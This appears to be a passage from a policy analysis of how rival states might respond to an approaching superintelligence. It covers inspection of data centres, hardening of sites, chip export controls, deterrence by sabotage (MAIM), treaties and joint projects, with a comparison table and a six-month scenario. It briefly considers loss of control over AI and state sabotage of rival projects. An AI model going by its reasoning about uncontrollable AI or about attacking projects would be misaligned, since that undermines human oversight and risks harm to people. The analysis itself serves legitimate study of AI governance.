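Inspection could ease this conflict. Inspectors need to know how many chips a project has and what those chips are doing, but they do not need a copy of the model. A state could therefore secure its model weights and let its rival inspect the rest. Inspection would have to begin before the state tightened security, or the rival would lose its spies' reports before it had anything to replace them.

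Hardening a data centre may alarm rivals, but the drone strikes on Gulf data centres in March 2026 gave owners an ordinary reason to do it. How much hardening reveals about a builder's intentions depends on how many harmless projects also harden their sites. Suppose one large project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and all such projects harden. If 30 per cent of harmless projects do the same, only 15 per cent of hardened projects are dangerous. If an agreement against hardening cut that 30 per cent to 5, 51 per cent of hardened projects would be dangerous. Such an agreement would make it easier to recognize a dangerous project, but it would leave ordinary data centres exposed in a war unrelated to superintelligence.

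Declaring a site for inspection also helps anyone who wants to attack it. This adds little risk for the largest data centres, which satellites can find anyway, but inspectors may also learn which power line or cooling plant the site depends on. In the inspection example, the builder would gain nothing by admitting inspectors if that knowledge doubled the damage from an attack. Inspectors could reduce the problem by examining the computing but not the power and cooling equipment.

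US export controls on chips may widen the American lead over China and give China a stronger motive for sabotage, but a narrower gap in computing power could make cheating harder to deter. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that follower from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

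As a compromise, the United States could sell China more chips that report their location, a feature that Hendrycks and colleagues think firmware updates could add. The United States would give up some of its advantage but know more about where China's chips are.

### Four responses under five conditions

A dagger (†) in the table marks a judgement. The other entries follow from arguments or models in the literature, few of which have been tested in practice.

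| Condition | National race | MAIM | Treaty | Joint project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Winning brings less advantage | Rivals have time to respond | Members have time to respond, but fixed limits wear down | Members can test each stage |
| Sudden progress | Winning brings most, with least time for safety | Sabotage may come too late | Response to cheating may come too late | Members may lose track of the work† |
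| Visible projects | Rivals can find targets | Works best | Works best | Members can watch for outside projects† |
| Hidden projects | Rivals may panic or notice nothing | Threat loses force | Cheating is harder to deter | Members may keep secret projects† |
| Small lead | No time to spare for safety | Delay can cost the builder its lead | Easier to find fair terms† | Members bargain as near equals† |
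| Large lead | More time for safety, but more alarm | Builder can absorb a delay | Leader has more to give up† | Leader has little reason to share† |
| Two capable states | Each may still hold back if the other does | Fewer projects to watch | Easier to negotiate | Easier to negotiate, but may deadlock |
| Many capable states | More pressure to cut corners | More saboteurs and more false alarms† | Harder to negotiate | Outsiders may race† |
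| Reliable control of AI | Winner may dominate | Rivals still fear domination | Members have more reason to cheat† | Host may seize the project |
| Unreliable control of AI | Everyone may lose | Sabotage gains time | A halt gains more time if it holds† | Safe only if members can stop the work† |

The speed of AI progress matters most for MAIM and a treaty, because both rely on a state noticing the danger and responding in time. In Gan's calibration, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and the first half of that progress takes about 15 of them. A rival that waited until the halfway point to raise the alarm would have about three months left.

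A large lead makes every response difficult, because it alarms rivals and lets the builder stay ahead even if it is delayed. The entries for a treaty and a joint project are judgement calls, because the leading builder might still accept either one if it feared losing control of its AI.

A larger number of capable states would make an agreement harder, though it might make sabotage more likely to succeed. If each rival independently had a 30 per cent chance of stopping a project, the chance that at least one of three rivals would stop it would be 66 per cent. But three nervous governments would also raise more false alarms than one.

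The purpose of both deterrence and a treaty depends on whether superintelligence can be controlled. If nobody can control it, a race has no winner and time for research is very valuable. If control is reliable, states still have to fear whoever gets superintelligence first, and a treaty might be weaker. The first article of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues forbids building superintelligence by any means, because they think the world cannot risk a single breakout. A government that was sure it could control superintelligence might see less reason to obey that ban.

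### Six months before a recursion

Suppose a country's spies report that its rival will start an intelligence recursion in six months. The country is six months behind its rival, and its analysts think the report is probably right. Both countries have nuclear weapons.

If both governments decided to race, the leader would continue its project and tighten security, while the follower would put more money and chips into its own. On Gan's timetable, a follower on the same path would be only 12 months into recursion when the leader finished, and less than halfway to the same capability. It could hardly expect to win without stealing the leader's model.

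The leader could spend some of its six months on safety and then negotiate from strength, as Aschenbrenner proposed. Rendall and colleagues find it unclear how this would work, since the follower would have to refrain from attacking and then accept the leader's terms or suffer defeat. They think a state would be especially likely to risk nuclear war if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion, which is when Aschenbrenner's plan would require the follower to hold back.

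Under MAIM, the follower would first try to confirm the report. It would then tell the leader what it knew, demand inspections and ask for a postponement. If the leader refused, the follower would start to escalate. A leader that expected this would admit inspectors or put off the recursion. Six months is long enough for the follower to make demands before it has to attack. But it would need access to the leader's systems before making them, because the demands would prompt the leader to look for intruders.

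MAIM fails here if the leader thinks the follower is bluffing or decides that it can tolerate the delay. If each successful attack delayed the leader by three months, two would erase its lead. That might persuade the leader to negotiate, but it might instead prompt its government to take over the project.

If the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues were already in force, the recursion would violate it, and the follower could ask for an inspection. But if the two countries were the United States and China, the leader could veto the request, and the follower would have to act alone. It could impose sanctions, attack, or resume its own research, which is the punishment in Gan's model. Resuming research is a weak threat, though, from a country six months behind a rival that is still advancing.

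Six months would probably be too short to negotiate a treaty from scratch. Six months of talks on the Baruch Plan produced no agreement. The two countries might still manage a temporary freeze, renewable every month, in which neither starts a recursion and each lets the other check its largest data centres.

A threat of sabotage could help bring about such a freeze if the follower accepted the same limits and promised to stop its own hostile operations. The freeze would fail if inspectors could not tell a recursion from ordinary work, or if either country had a hidden site.

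A joint project would demand the most from the leader, which would have to stop six months short of its goal, put its researchers and chips into a shared organization, and give the follower a vote on whether to continue. The follower would have to close its own project and call off any attack. A leader confident of controlling the AI would have little reason to agree, but one without that confidence might prefer a joint project to continuing alone.

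Even two willing governments could not build such an organization in six months. Intelsat took nine years to get its permanent rules. The two countries could start by sharing safety research, but the follower would learn more about the leader's methods as the partnership deepened. If the partnership then broke up, they would resume the race almost level. Each would then have less time to respond if the other pulled ahead in secret.
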